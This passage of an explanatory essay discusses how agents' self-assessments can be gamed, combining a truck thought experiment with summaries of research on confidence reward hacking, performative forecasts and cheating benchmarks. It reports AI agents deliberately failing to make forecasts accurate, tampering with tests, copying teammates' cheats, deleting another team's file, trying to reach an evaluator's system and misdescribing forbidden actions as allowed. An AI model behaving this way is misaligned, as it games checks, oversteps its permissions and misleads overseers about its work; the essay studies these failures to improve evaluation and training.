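They also write that a truck with too much or too little confidence will have a higher Brier score than a well-calibrated one. This holds when both trucks are equally likely to deliver. But a truck that delivers in 99 per cent of runs and claims to be certain of delivery is slightly overconfident, and its expected score is 0.01, far better than the 0.16 of a calibrated truck that delivers in 80 per cent.

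A Brier score also needs a probability. An evaluator can recover one from the pass-or-fail version of I_O, but not from the version that accounts for margins, which gave 0.33 for a truck that cleared its threshold in 80 per cent of runs.

A low Brier score is still useful evidence about the event the agent forecast. If the surrendering truck forecasts with certainty that it will stay within the limit, and does so on 100 trips, its score is 0. If the trips are independent and equally difficult, this record also puts its failure rate below about 3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The dispatcher can therefore trust the forecast about points, at least on similar routes.

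Israelsen and colleagues mention earlier work that used the score with either actual or simulated performance. The choice matters because if the results come from the same model as the forecasts, a truck that underestimates the speed of the motorcycles will also appear well calibrated, since the simulated motorcycles are just as slow. Results from real roads would expose that error, but not the loophole unless someone also recorded deliveries.

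### DARPA's criteria

DARPA (2019) launched its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme with the example of a rider who chooses between vehicles using information about how competent each one is. The programme, now complete, aimed to build learning systems that know their own abilities and the conditions under which they learned them. According to DARPA's *CAML* page, this knowledge would also help operators decide how much autonomy to grant a machine.

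Israelsen and colleagues list four criteria that the programme used for validating self-assessments:

- Coverage: does the assessment include everything that influences competence?
- Correctness: does it get the effect of each influence right?
- Fidelity: does it predict the level of competence accurately?
- Reliability: does the agent maintain the level it stated?

These criteria test much more than a Brier score, which Israelsen and colleagues connect only with fidelity. A truck's forecasts might be accurate on dry roads but leave out the effect of rain, and asking about coverage could reveal this before the first wet day.

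The criteria depend on what the evaluator means by competence. If competence means losing no more than 1,500 points, the surrendering truck can satisfy all four criteria. It accounts for everything that affects its loss, predicts that loss exactly and repeats it on every run. If competence means delivering doughnuts, the same self-assessment fails on fidelity, because it implies a success rate of 100 per cent when the actual rate is zero.

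DARPA bars agents from using their self-assessments to improve themselves, which keeps the report separate from the behaviour it describes. If a truck reports a 70 per cent chance of delivery and drives the same way whatever it reports, comparing the reported chance with its results tests the report. If the truck used its reports to choose policies, it could learn to favour policies that score well or are easy to predict, and the comparison would no longer test the report alone.

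The condition therefore removes one cause of invalid reports, the use of the competency standard as an objective, but leaves the others. For example, the surrendering truck only maximises its reward and never uses its self-assessment.

### People who act on the reports

In the study of 255 people who played the dispatcher, those who saw both indicators completed more deliveries on average than those who saw one or neither, and reported slightly more trust in the truck. Since the task was difficult, Israelsen and colleagues take this small increase in trust as a sign that the reports gave people reasonable expectations and did not simply make them more trusting.

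The study did not test invalid reports, so it doesn't show how much harm they would do or how quickly people would notice. Israelsen and colleagues cite another study that included randomly generated reports for comparison and had similar findings. But a report based on a loophole can be wrong in the same direction every time, unlike a random report, which is unrelated to competence.

Suppose a dispatcher has to decide on ten trips, and earns 1 point for a delivery, loses 2 for a capture and loses 0.1 for cancelling. The truck would deliver on five short routes and surrender on five long ones, and the dispatcher follows every report.

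| Reports | Decisions | Dispatcher's expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast delivery correctly | Approves the short routes and cancels the long ones | 4.5 |
| Random, favourable half the time | Approves half of each on average | −3 |
| Forecast correctly that the truck will stay within the limit | Approves all ten | −5 |

Under these assumptions, accurate reports about the wrong event do more harm than random ones. A dispatcher who saw several captures would probably stop relying on the reports for long routes. But on the first long trip, the dispatcher would have only the truck's good record on short routes as evidence, which would make the report more convincing.

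## Why rewarding accurate self-assessment can reward failure

An obvious way to improve an agent's self-assessment is to reward it more in training when its forecasts of its own success have a better Brier score. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so it favours honest forecasts, but this guarantee assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes it. It holds for a weather forecaster, who can't make it rain, but not for a truck that forecasts its own delivery, because the truck's driving affects whether the delivery succeeds.

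### The arithmetic of failing on purpose

Let c be the truck's stated chance of delivery and p its actual chance. Suppose its only reward is the Brier score with the sign reversed, so that it loses the squared error of each forecast. If it reports honestly, with c equal to p, its expected reward is

−p(1 − p)

This is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and lowest, at −0.25, when p is one half. A truck that delivers in 80 per cent of runs and forecasts that rate earns −0.16, less than the 0 earned by a truck that gives up and forecasts failure. Certain delivery would also earn 0, but the truck can seldom guarantee delivery, while it can nearly always guarantee failure.

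A designer can add 1 point for each success and multiply the squared error by a weight k. The expected reward for an honest forecast is then

p − kp(1 − p)

The table shows this reward for an agent that tries its best. An agent that fails on purpose and forecasts failure earns 0 in every column.

| Chance of success when trying | Success only (k = 0) | k = 1 | k = 2 | Brier score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
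| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.21 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.48 | −0.16 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An agent with a 30 per cent chance of success does better by trying when k = 1, but by failing deliberately when k = 2.

The slope of the expected reward is 1 − k + 2kp, which is smallest at p = 0, where it equals 1 − k. If k is at most 1, the expected reward therefore never falls as p rises. If k = 2, it falls until p reaches 25 per cent and returns to zero only at 50 per cent.

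In the earlier sections, the truck gave up because its designer set too large a penalty for time on the road. Here the fault is instead in how much the Brier score counts relative to the reward for success. The reward for success is itself right, and the Brier score still makes honest self-assessment the truck's best strategy, whatever it decides to do.

### Confidence reward hacking

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, study this problem in language models that answer questions and state their confidence. They call it confidence reward hacking when a reward gives the model an incentive to answer wrongly so that its stated confidence will be accurate. An answer such as "Unknown" counts as wrong.

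In the general version, a model that states confidence c earns f(c) if its answer is right and g(c) if it is wrong. A reward scheme is called non-hackable if it has three properties. More confidence must never reduce the reward for a right answer or increase the reward for a wrong one. Stating confidence honestly must earn the highest expected reward, and an honest model's expected reward must never fall as its chance of being right increases.

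Their main theorem turns these properties into conditions that a designer can check. A scheme with smooth reward functions is non-hackable if and only if:

1. there is a function h for which f′(c) = (c − 1)h(c) and g′(c) = c·h(c);
2. h(c) is never positive;
3. as c approaches 0, f(c) is at least as large as g(c).

The first condition balances the two rewards so that a model can't gain by reporting slightly more or less confidence than it has. The second ensures that the honest report maximises the expected reward rather than minimising it. If h is always negative, the honest report is the only best one. Rewarding only right answers makes h = 0, so the model has no reason to fail, but also no reason to report its confidence truthfully.

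The third condition preserves the model's incentive to make an effort. When the first condition holds, the slope of an honest model's expected reward is f(c) − g(c), the difference between what it earns for a right answer and for a wrong one. The second condition means that this difference grows with confidence, so the designer only has to check it at zero confidence. With the Brier score and k = 2, a right answer given with zero confidence earns −1, which is less than the 0 earned by a wrong one.

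A logarithmic score fails this test however small its weight. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, so the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the model's stated confidence approaches zero, and no fixed bonus for right answers can make up for it. With a weight of 1, the model gets a higher expected reward by failing on purpose on any question that it has less than about a 65 per cent chance of getting right. A designer can still use the logarithmic score safely by giving it a small weight and not allowing the model to state a confidence near zero.

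The scheme with k = 1 can also be shown to be safe by comparing it to a set of quizzes. Each quiz gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for no answer, and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. A contestant should answer if the chance of being right is above t. Tan and colleagues prove that every non-hackable scheme is a weighted sum of such quizzes with different values of t, plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers. A contestant who answers only when the chance is above t can't expect to lose points on any quiz, so more ability never lowers the expected score. The Brier scheme with k = 1 is the sum with weight 2(1 − t) on each quiz. A contestant with a 30 per cent chance of being right would answer the quizzes where t is below 0.3 and expect to score 0.09 in total, the same as in the table.

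### What the models learned

Tan and colleagues trained three small language models, Qwen 2.5 (3 billion parameters), Qwen 3 (4 billion) and Gemma 4 E2B. They used two sets of mathematics problems (BigMath and DeepMath-103K) and HotpotQA, whose questions come with source texts. They also made a harder version, HotpotQA-Modified, by removing two sources at random from each question, so the model sometimes had to rely on what it already knew. Only Qwen 2.5 was trained on all four datasets.

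The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 on HotpotQA-Modified. A lower Brier score means more accurate forecasts.

| Training reward | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | Brier score on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 63% | 21% | 0.73 |
| Right answers and Brier score, k = 1 | 63% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Right answers and Brier score, k = 2 | 53% | 10% | 0.06 |
| Right answers and logarithmic score, weight 1 | 20% | 2% | 0.01 |
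| Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0.00 |

An evaluator who looked only at the last column would rank these models in almost exactly the wrong order, because the best forecaster has stopped answering questions. Training on the logarithmic score alone also reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Both results held for every model and dataset that Tan and colleagues tested.

With k = 2, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. This fits the arithmetic, since failing increases the expected reward only when the chance of success is below 50 per cent. Tan and colleagues picked three questions from the last step of training to illustrate this. The model answered each one eight times. For one question, it named the same company every time, with a confidence of 60 or 70 per cent. For another, it gave up six times, with answers such as "Unknown" and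 a confidence of 0. It gave up on the third every time.

The same reward had very different effects in other experiments. On BigMath, k = 2 reduced accuracy only from 95.4 to 95.3 per cent on easy questions and from 32.3 to 31.9 per cent on hard ones. On DeepMath-103K, it reduced Qwen 2.5's accuracy to nearly zero. Tan and colleagues do not settle what determines whether a model will exploit a loophole in its reward.

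The BigMath result is surprising, because the average chance of success on hard questions was well below 50 per cent. The hard questions may have included some that the model could nearly always answer and others that it nearly always got wrong. Giving up on the second group would then barely reduce accuracy. The average alone isn't enough to tell whether this happened.

Results for the other models mostly agree with the theory. On the hard questions in HotpotQA-Modified, Qwen 3 declined to answer 53 per cent of the time with k = 2, compared with 6 per cent when rewarded only for right answers. Gemma's overall accuracy fell from 40 to 30 per cent with k = 2. But the logarithmic reward, which in theory gives a stronger incentive to hack, left Gemma's accuracy at 42 per cent. Qwen 3 showed no sign of hacking on DeepMath-103K under either reward.

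### Exceptions among the safe rewards

Models trained with non-hackable schemes were mostly about as accurate as models rewarded only for right answers. The largest exception was a scheme that resembles the Brier score at low confidence and the logarithmic score at high confidence. Under this scheme, Qwen 2.5's accuracy on DeepMath-103K fell from 53 to 33 per cent on easy questions and from 42 to 29 per cent on hard ones.

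The theorem shows that failing on purpose isn't the best policy under such a reward, but it doesn't show that training will find the best policy. Tan and colleagues suggest that heavy penalties for overconfidence push a model towards low-confidence answers early in training. Those answers are less often right, so the model has fewer right answers to learn from.

The effect was milder with k = 1. Qwen 3 declined to answer a quarter of the hard questions in HotpotQA-Modified, about as many as before training, and got 19 per cent right instead of 21. The incentive to try is weak when success is unlikely. For an honest model with a 10 per cent chance of being right, the expected reward for trying is 0.10 if only right answers count, but 0.01 with k = 1, which is easily lost in the randomness of training.

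A few results are weak evidence about hacking. When Qwen 3 trained on DeepMath-103K, more than half its responses were badly formatted under three of the rewards, including the one given only for correct answers. Its accuracy under that reward was 45 per cent, so that run is a poor baseline for judging the others.

### Is giving up a failure?

When a model doesn't know the answer, a guess labelled "30 per cent" usually gives the user more information than "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, and a user who has no use for such guesses can ignore them. Answering "Unknown" could still be defended as the honest response. Tan and colleagues accept that it is sometimes desirable, and their method for building rewards includes a way to encourage it. But the k = 2 reward makes the model give up at a threshold of 50 per cent, which follows from the formula and which nobody chose for the user's benefit.

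Choosing a threshold deliberately also takes care. Tan and colleagues' construction shifts a safe reward so that it decreases as the chance of success rises to a chosen threshold, then increases above it. If a designer applies this to the Brier scheme with k = 1 and a threshold of 20 per cent, an honest model's expected reward becomes (p − 0.2)². A model that always fails gets 0.04, so trying yields a higher reward only if the chance of success exceeds 40 per cent.

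The defence is weaker for agents that act, because they can do damage that a language model answering "Unknown" does not. If a truck makes its forecast come true by driving into the gang, the doughnuts are lost, and the dispatcher would much rather have cancelled the trip.

### Why earlier experiments found no hacking

The k = 1 scheme comes from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, who trained language models to reason about a question and then give an answer and their confidence in it. Rewarding only correct answers made calibration worse. Adding the Brier score to the reward substantially improved calibration, and accuracy stayed high on the kinds of questions used in training and on others.

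According to Tan and colleagues, the earlier paper proves that this combination rewards both right answers and accurate confidence. The paper also tested rewards that allow hacking, but did not show concrete evidence of it on practical datasets. This is compatible with Tan and colleagues' own findings, because they saw almost no effect of the k = 2 reward on BigMath or on the original HotpotQA, where Qwen 2.5's accuracy was 65 per cent with the reward and 66 per cent without it. An experimenter who tried only those datasets could reasonably have concluded that the danger was theoretical.

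### Forecasting a whole task

Answering a question takes one step, but an agent may need dozens of actions to complete a task. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a language-model agent (Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters) to state at every step how confident it was that the whole attempt would succeed.

Some of the training used recordings of past attempts in three simulated environments for household tasks, text games and online shopping. The results were already fixed, so the agent couldn't influence them and McCarthy's assumption held. This training shows that an agent can learn to forecast, but not whether it would fail on purpose.

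The live training, which used household tasks, is more relevant. The agent received 1 point for success and, at each step, 1 minus the squared error of its forecast. Success and the Brier score had equal weight, so this is in effect the k = 1 scheme. A small bonus also discouraged the agent from always giving extreme or identical forecasts.

The untrained agent succeeded in 20.1 per cent of attempts. Four versions of the training produced success rates of 18.9 to 20.3 per cent, so the agent did not learn to fail. A control version, which rewarded success and correct formatting but not accurate forecasts, produced a success rate of 18.8 per cent.

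The agent's Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, but this overstates how much its forecasts improved. Only 5.7 per cent of all steps belonged to successful attempts, partly because failed attempts tend to last longer, so an agent that always forecast a 5.7 per cent chance of success would score 0.054. Hathidara therefore attributes much of the improvement to the agent learning how rarely it succeeds.

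Comparing steps with one another gives better evidence of skill. Among the tenth of early steps where the agent was most confident, the success rate rose from 49 per cent to between 56 and 66 per cent. The agent had become better at recognising which tasks it would fail. It did not detectably improve at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same household task, although it did improve at this early on in the text games.

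This experiment supports the theory only weakly. Hathidara ran each version once and did not test a reward based on the Brier score alone or one with k above 1. The agent's success rate of 20 per cent would have made it a good test of whether k = 2 leads to deliberate failure. The control's success rate didn't improve either, so the training may have been too weak to change how the agent acted. The text games are more convincing on this point, because the agent's success rate rose from 15 to 26 per cent while it was earning reward for accurate forecasts.

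### When people react to the forecast

In all these experiments, the model influenced the result only through its own actions. A truck's forecast can also influence the result through the dispatcher, who reads it and decides what to do. Researchers call such forecasts performative. For example, a newspaper's prediction of a bank run may lead customers to withdraw their money.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) defines a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster expects to happen once the forecast is known. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the honest forecast gets the highest expected score when forecasts don't affect outcomes. The paper proves that under any such rule, a dishonest forecast can sometimes score higher when forecasts do affect outcomes. Under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring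 forecast is almost never honest unless it is at the edge of the scale.

Suppose the dispatcher gives more support to trucks that seem likely to succeed, so that each extra 10 percentage points in the forecast adds 5 points to the actual chance of delivery. The table shows two trucks that earn reward only for a good Brier score.

| Actual chance of delivery after a forecast of c | Honest forecast | Best-scoring forecast | Actual chance after that forecast |
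|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 + 0.5c | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| 0.3 + 0.5c | 60% | 100% | 80% |

Both trucks reduce their expected squared error from 0.24 to 0.20 by making the result more certain. The truck with the poorer prospects does this by forecasting failure. It drives the same way as before, but the forecast causes it to lose half its deliveries.

Adding 1 point for each delivery (k = 1) removes the reason to forecast failure, but a dishonest forecast can still score highest. The truck in the top row would now score highest by forecasting 100 per cent, even though it would then deliver in only 70 per cent of runs. Tan and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the stated confidence doesn't affect the chance of success.

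The size of a forecast's error depends on how much the forecast influences the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes, chose at random how the forecasts affected the result, and scored them with the Brier rule. Errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were common.

They prove that when there are only two outcomes, such as delivery and failure, a designer who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can choose a scoring rule that keeps the best forecast as close to honest as desired. But such a rule has to penalise errors far more at some probabilities than at others. In their example, the stakes are exponentially higher near a forecast of two thirds than near one half. An agent trained this way might forecast well at one end of the scale and badly at the other.

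With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can do this. Some error always remains possible, and when the influence is weak, that error is at least proportional to its strength. A proper scoring rule could therefore, in principle, keep a truck nearly honest if it reports only its chance of delivery, but not if it reports separate chances of delivery, capture and breakdown.

A nearly honest agent may still be able to choose which forecast to make true. If several forecasts would each come true once made, either the highest or the lowest gets the best expected score under a proper scoring rule. A truck that can choose how hard to try is in a similar position, since it can honestly forecast any chance of delivery up to the best it can manage. Under the Brier score alone, certain delivery and certain failure score equally well, but failure is easier to guarantee.

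### Asking for a forecast of each option

Sometimes no forecast can be accurate. Suppose the dispatcher sends an escort whenever the truck forecasts less than a 50 per cent chance of delivery. The truck delivers in 90 per cent of runs with an escort and 20 per cent without one. Any forecast below 50 per cent is then too low because it brings an escort, and any other forecast is too high because it doesn't.

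Boeken and colleagues show that the forecaster can avoid this problem by giving a separate forecast for each possible decision. The truck would report a 20 per cent chance of delivery if it goes alone and a 90 per cent chance if it has an escort. Both forecasts stay correct whatever the dispatcher decides, as long as they affect delivery only through the decision about the escort.

Rewarding them is then difficult because the dispatcher sees the result of only the chosen option. An example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work fits the truck with a few changes. The truck has a 50 per cent chance of delivery on Road A and a 25 per cent chance on Road B, and the dispatcher picks the road with the higher forecast. If the truck reports both chances accurately, it takes Road A and its expected Brier reward is −0.25. If it reports only a 20 per cent chance on Road A, the dispatcher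 picks Road B and the expected reward rises to −0.19. The false forecast for Road A is never checked because the truck takes Road B, for which its forecast is accurate.

They also prove that no ordinary scoring rule, apart from trivial ones such as a constant payment, ensures correct forecasts for all the ways people might react to the forecasts, even where correct forecasts exist for every option.

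Knowing how the dispatcher decides makes the problem easier. If the truck earns only 1 point per delivery, it has no reason to steer the dispatcher to Road B. It also has no reason to be accurate, since claiming a 90 per cent chance on Road A would earn as much as an honest report. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a scoring rule with a weight smaller than the difference in value between any two options, which here is 0.25. With a weight of 0.2 on 1 minus the squared error, an honest report earns 0.65, the 90 per cent claim earns 0.62, and steering to Road B earns 0.41. If each success is worth 1 point and each failure nothing, the earlier arithmetic shows that any weight up to 1 also works, and the designer doesn't need to know the difference in advance.

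Another of their solutions removes the reward for predictability itself. Of the expected squared error, only the part (p − c)² measures inaccuracy. If n runs under the same decision have a success rate of p̂, the evaluator can estimate that part as

(p̂ − c)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

The subtracted term accounts for luck in the observed success rate. The method needs at least two runs for each option. A truck that delivers in 80 per cent of runs and one that always surrenders both have an expected penalty of 0 if they forecast honestly, so surrendering no longer earns more.

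This works if the truck knows its own chance of delivery, as the theory assumes. Suppose the truck's chance on a new route is equally likely to be 60 or 100 per cent. Its best forecast is 80 per cent, which has an expected penalty of 0.04. Deliberate failure still has a penalty of 0, because an agent that is unsure of its ability can always make itself predictable by failing.

Oesterheld and colleagues describe training methods that avoid the incentive to influence results through forecasts. In each round, the forecaster adjusts its forecast to fit the results that followed the previous one, treating those results as fixed. The truck whose honest forecast is 40 per cent might start by forecasting 100 per cent, after which it delivers in 70 per cent of runs. It then forecasts 70 per cent and delivers in 55 per cent, and later rounds bring it closer to 40 per cent. The truck gets no credit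 for making its deliveries easier to predict, so it needs a separate reward for delivering.

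## What language-model agents do when judged by external standards

A language-model agent is a language model that can act over many steps, for example by reading files and running programs. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a test or grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This fits the description of an MDP fairly well. The state is all the text so far, including the results of earlier actions, and an action is the next piece of text or command. If a coding agent earns a point whenever its program passes a set of tests, that point is the written reward, while the intended reward is for a program that works. An agent whose program passes the tests without working has exploited a loophole, as the surrendering truck does.

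The account fits less well after training, when the agent usually earns no reward and has only its instructions, which may mention a test it should pass. An evaluator who catches it cheating can't tell from that alone whether it learned the habit in training or took its instructions too literally. The agent may also face thousands of kinds of task, so no single return sums up its competence. Evaluators instead use benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The truck computes its report from simulated runs, but a language model usually just writes one, such as "the program works", without using a formula to derive it from its results.

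An agent that scores well on a benchmark but performs poorly in practice may have pursued the score at the expense of the task. It may also lack an ability that the benchmark didn't test, or the benchmark may be faulty.

### Passing by forbidden means

The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, in December 2026. One of the tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and a model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. For example, one agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

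OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, compared with 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each rate averages 25 scenarios equally, so a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario, and in no others, would score 0.8 per cent. A few runs could therefore change the order of the models with the lowest rates, but a model can reach 62.8 per cent only by cheating in at least 16 scenarios.

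These rates suggest that some agents pursue a stated goal by means the user would reject. But some cases may be carelessness, which is a lack of ability. The agent that deleted the file, for example, may have failed to check whether anyone needed it. Somebody also has to decide where each boundary lies, and outsiders can't easily check those decisions because Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data.

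The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a hidden code while keeping to set rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that more capable models did not clearly do so more or less often. AISI concludes that the details of a model's training matter a great deal. It used a language model to monitor the runs and treats the rates as minimums because the monitor may have missed some attempts. AISI also reviews runs by hand, and as far as it knows, none of its published capability results includes a successful cheat.

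A faulty test can lead a model to cheat. AISI had set up one task incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model being tested kept trying to cheat, and eventually set off a security alert by trying to reach AISI's evaluation system from outside.

Counting how often agents cheat usually depends on human reviewers or another model, and both make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in coding tasks so that software can reliably detect when an agent uses them. In *Countdown-Code*, a model can either solve a mathematical problem or manipulate the test, and researchers compare the test result with the correct answer to detect manipulation. A low count in such tasks is good evidence about the planted shortcuts but doesn't rule out others.

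### Cheating that spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems whose tests they could not all pass honestly, because one test in each problem required a wrong answer. Vaid instructed the agents not to tamper with the tests or tailor their code to particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents, each a separate session with a model. About 80 per cent used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

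When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. When Vaid told lone agents that a submission counted as accepted if its code passed the visible tests, 30 out of 68 (44 per cent) cheated. Among agents in teams who were not told this and saw no earlier work, 4 out of 68 cheated. Nobody retrained the models or rewarded them for passing, so stating the standard was apparently enough to make many of them pursue it.

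In other experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. The table shows the share of agents that cheated, by the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Vaid also reports a larger difference in live teams, where 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat and 4 per cent did after seeing only honest work. The table is a better guide to the size of the effect, because the problems on which somebody in the live teams had already cheated may have been the most tempting to cheat on.

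Vaid considers two explanations for why agents copied cheats. Agents may have taken the acceptance of a cheat as permission. They often gave the acceptance as their reason for copying, and telling them that an audit had reversed it cut the cheating rate from 96 to 68 per cent. A teammate's code may also have shown agents how to pass a test that every correct solution failed. This would explain why many agents copied cheats that the record marked as rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway.

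If acceptance acts as permission, the agents that were honest when alone changed their behaviour because they had a new idea of what the standard allowed. If the code instead taught them how to cheat, some of them may have been honest only because they had not found a way to do it themselves.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises the possibility that agents who copy exploits were already inclined to cheat. In one real incident, agents picked up exploits from a shared message board, but they probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Prior inclination can't explain the results in the table, because Vaid decided what each agent saw. It is harder to rule out in Vaid's networks of 256 agents, where only the first cheater was planted. There, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated,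 compared with 2 per cent of the rest. The overall cheating rate on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, but only to 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings.

Some of the experiments found no effect. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It was the only Anthropic model in the study, and Vaid cites other work in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent went on to cheat on a new problem within the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

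Every problem contained a faulty test, so these rates measure what agents do when the standard is wrong, not how often the standard is wrong in ordinary work.

### High scores and real work

Cheating can greatly inflate a score. In *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), as summarised by the technology site tbreak, 100 agents worked on proofs and shared what they learned. After they had genuinely solved 37 problems, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, which helped the group clear the other 34 in 27 minutes. Counting accepted proofs would give the agents a score of 71. About 24 per cent of the agents objected, for example by checking the false proofs and warning the others, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

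The US standards agency NIST searched records of earlier benchmark runs and found that some agents had solved tasks using information they were not supposed to have. NIST checked each successful case by hand but says its search may have missed others.

Scores can also overstate competence when no model cheats. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning experiments, and grades the results by the standards it applies to its staff. In an October round with six models and 11 tasks, the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 per cent of the requirements on average (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, still count this as failure because a person would have to find and fix every mistake.

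Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models did Epoch's work to the staff standard in the November round either. Two of the six lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, so leading the index did not mean that a model could meet that standard.

Developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on benchmarks. Hong, Burnham and Bye give this as one reason why benchmark scores exceed real performance, and compare it to teaching a pupil to the test. They also point out that many benchmarks contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and that their designers often calibrate them against earlier models instead of people. A model could do well on such a benchmark and badly at work even if nobody had optimised the score.

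Averaging can also hide a difference in abilities. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, but on software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. The overall index would be a poor guide for a job that is mainly software engineering, even if every benchmark in it were sound. Similar index scores don't always mislead, though, since these two models did equally well on Epoch's October tasks.

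Epoch alone sets and grades the work tasks, so its taste affects the results, especially in graphic design. It also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, so the finding that no model met the standard on any task is partly a result of which tasks Epoch kept. Benchmarks have faults too. Of eight that Epoch reviewed in October, it verified one, judged three to be flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

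Comparing a score that agents can work towards with one that they can't would give better evidence of optimisation. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses this design to study agents that repeatedly revise code to improve its measured performance. The researchers hold back a set of real tasks and check whether the improvement carries over. If the measured score rises but the results on those tasks don't, lack of ability can't be the whole explanation, because the agent was able to raise the score.

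Lack of ability is the simplest explanation for agents' low scores on the Remote Labor Index, which covers paid freelance projects such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges decide whether an agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 per cent of projects and GPT-5.5 on 6.3 per cent. The best agent at the index's launch succeeded on 2.5 per cent. The newer models also had better supporting software, which may explain some of the increase.

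### Scores that reward guessing

An accuracy score can favour the less useful of two models. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong or missing answer earns 0, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first leaves the remaining 40 blank, while the second guesses and gets 4 of them right. The second model has higher accuracy, 64 per cent against 60, but it has also given 36 wrong answers. If a point were deducted for each wrong answer, the second model would score 28 and the first would still score 60. Kalai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Nature* that accuracy scores reward language models for guessing in this way.

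The fault starts in the test, and becomes optimisation of the standard if developers train or select models by their accuracy, which favours models that never leave a blank. Frequent wrong answers don't prove that developers have done this, since a model may be mistakenly confident rather than inclined to bluff. Rewarding only accurate confidence has the opposite fault. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, models rewarded this way learned to stop answering.

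### What agents report about their own work

When AISI asked models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited, the models did not reliably mention their attempts to cheat, and they described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. Even when they acknowledged an action that broke the rules, they often said it was allowed. This makes their reports poor evidence of whether they cheated, but they were not necessarily hiding anything. AISI accepts that some may have misunderstood the rules, in which case they would have described a forbidden action as allowed without any incentive to mislead.

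The models' written reasoning was inconclusive, because they often cheated without discussing it there. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

Epoch found a report by GPT-6 Astra that looked honest but was wrong. The model had run a pilot experiment on other models and set their text limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. Hong and colleagues describe how it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. This resembles the truck that underestimates the speed of the motorcycles, because the same mistake spoiled both the experiment and the report. The mistake looks like a lack of ability, and nothing in the episode suggests that the model was trying to raise a score.

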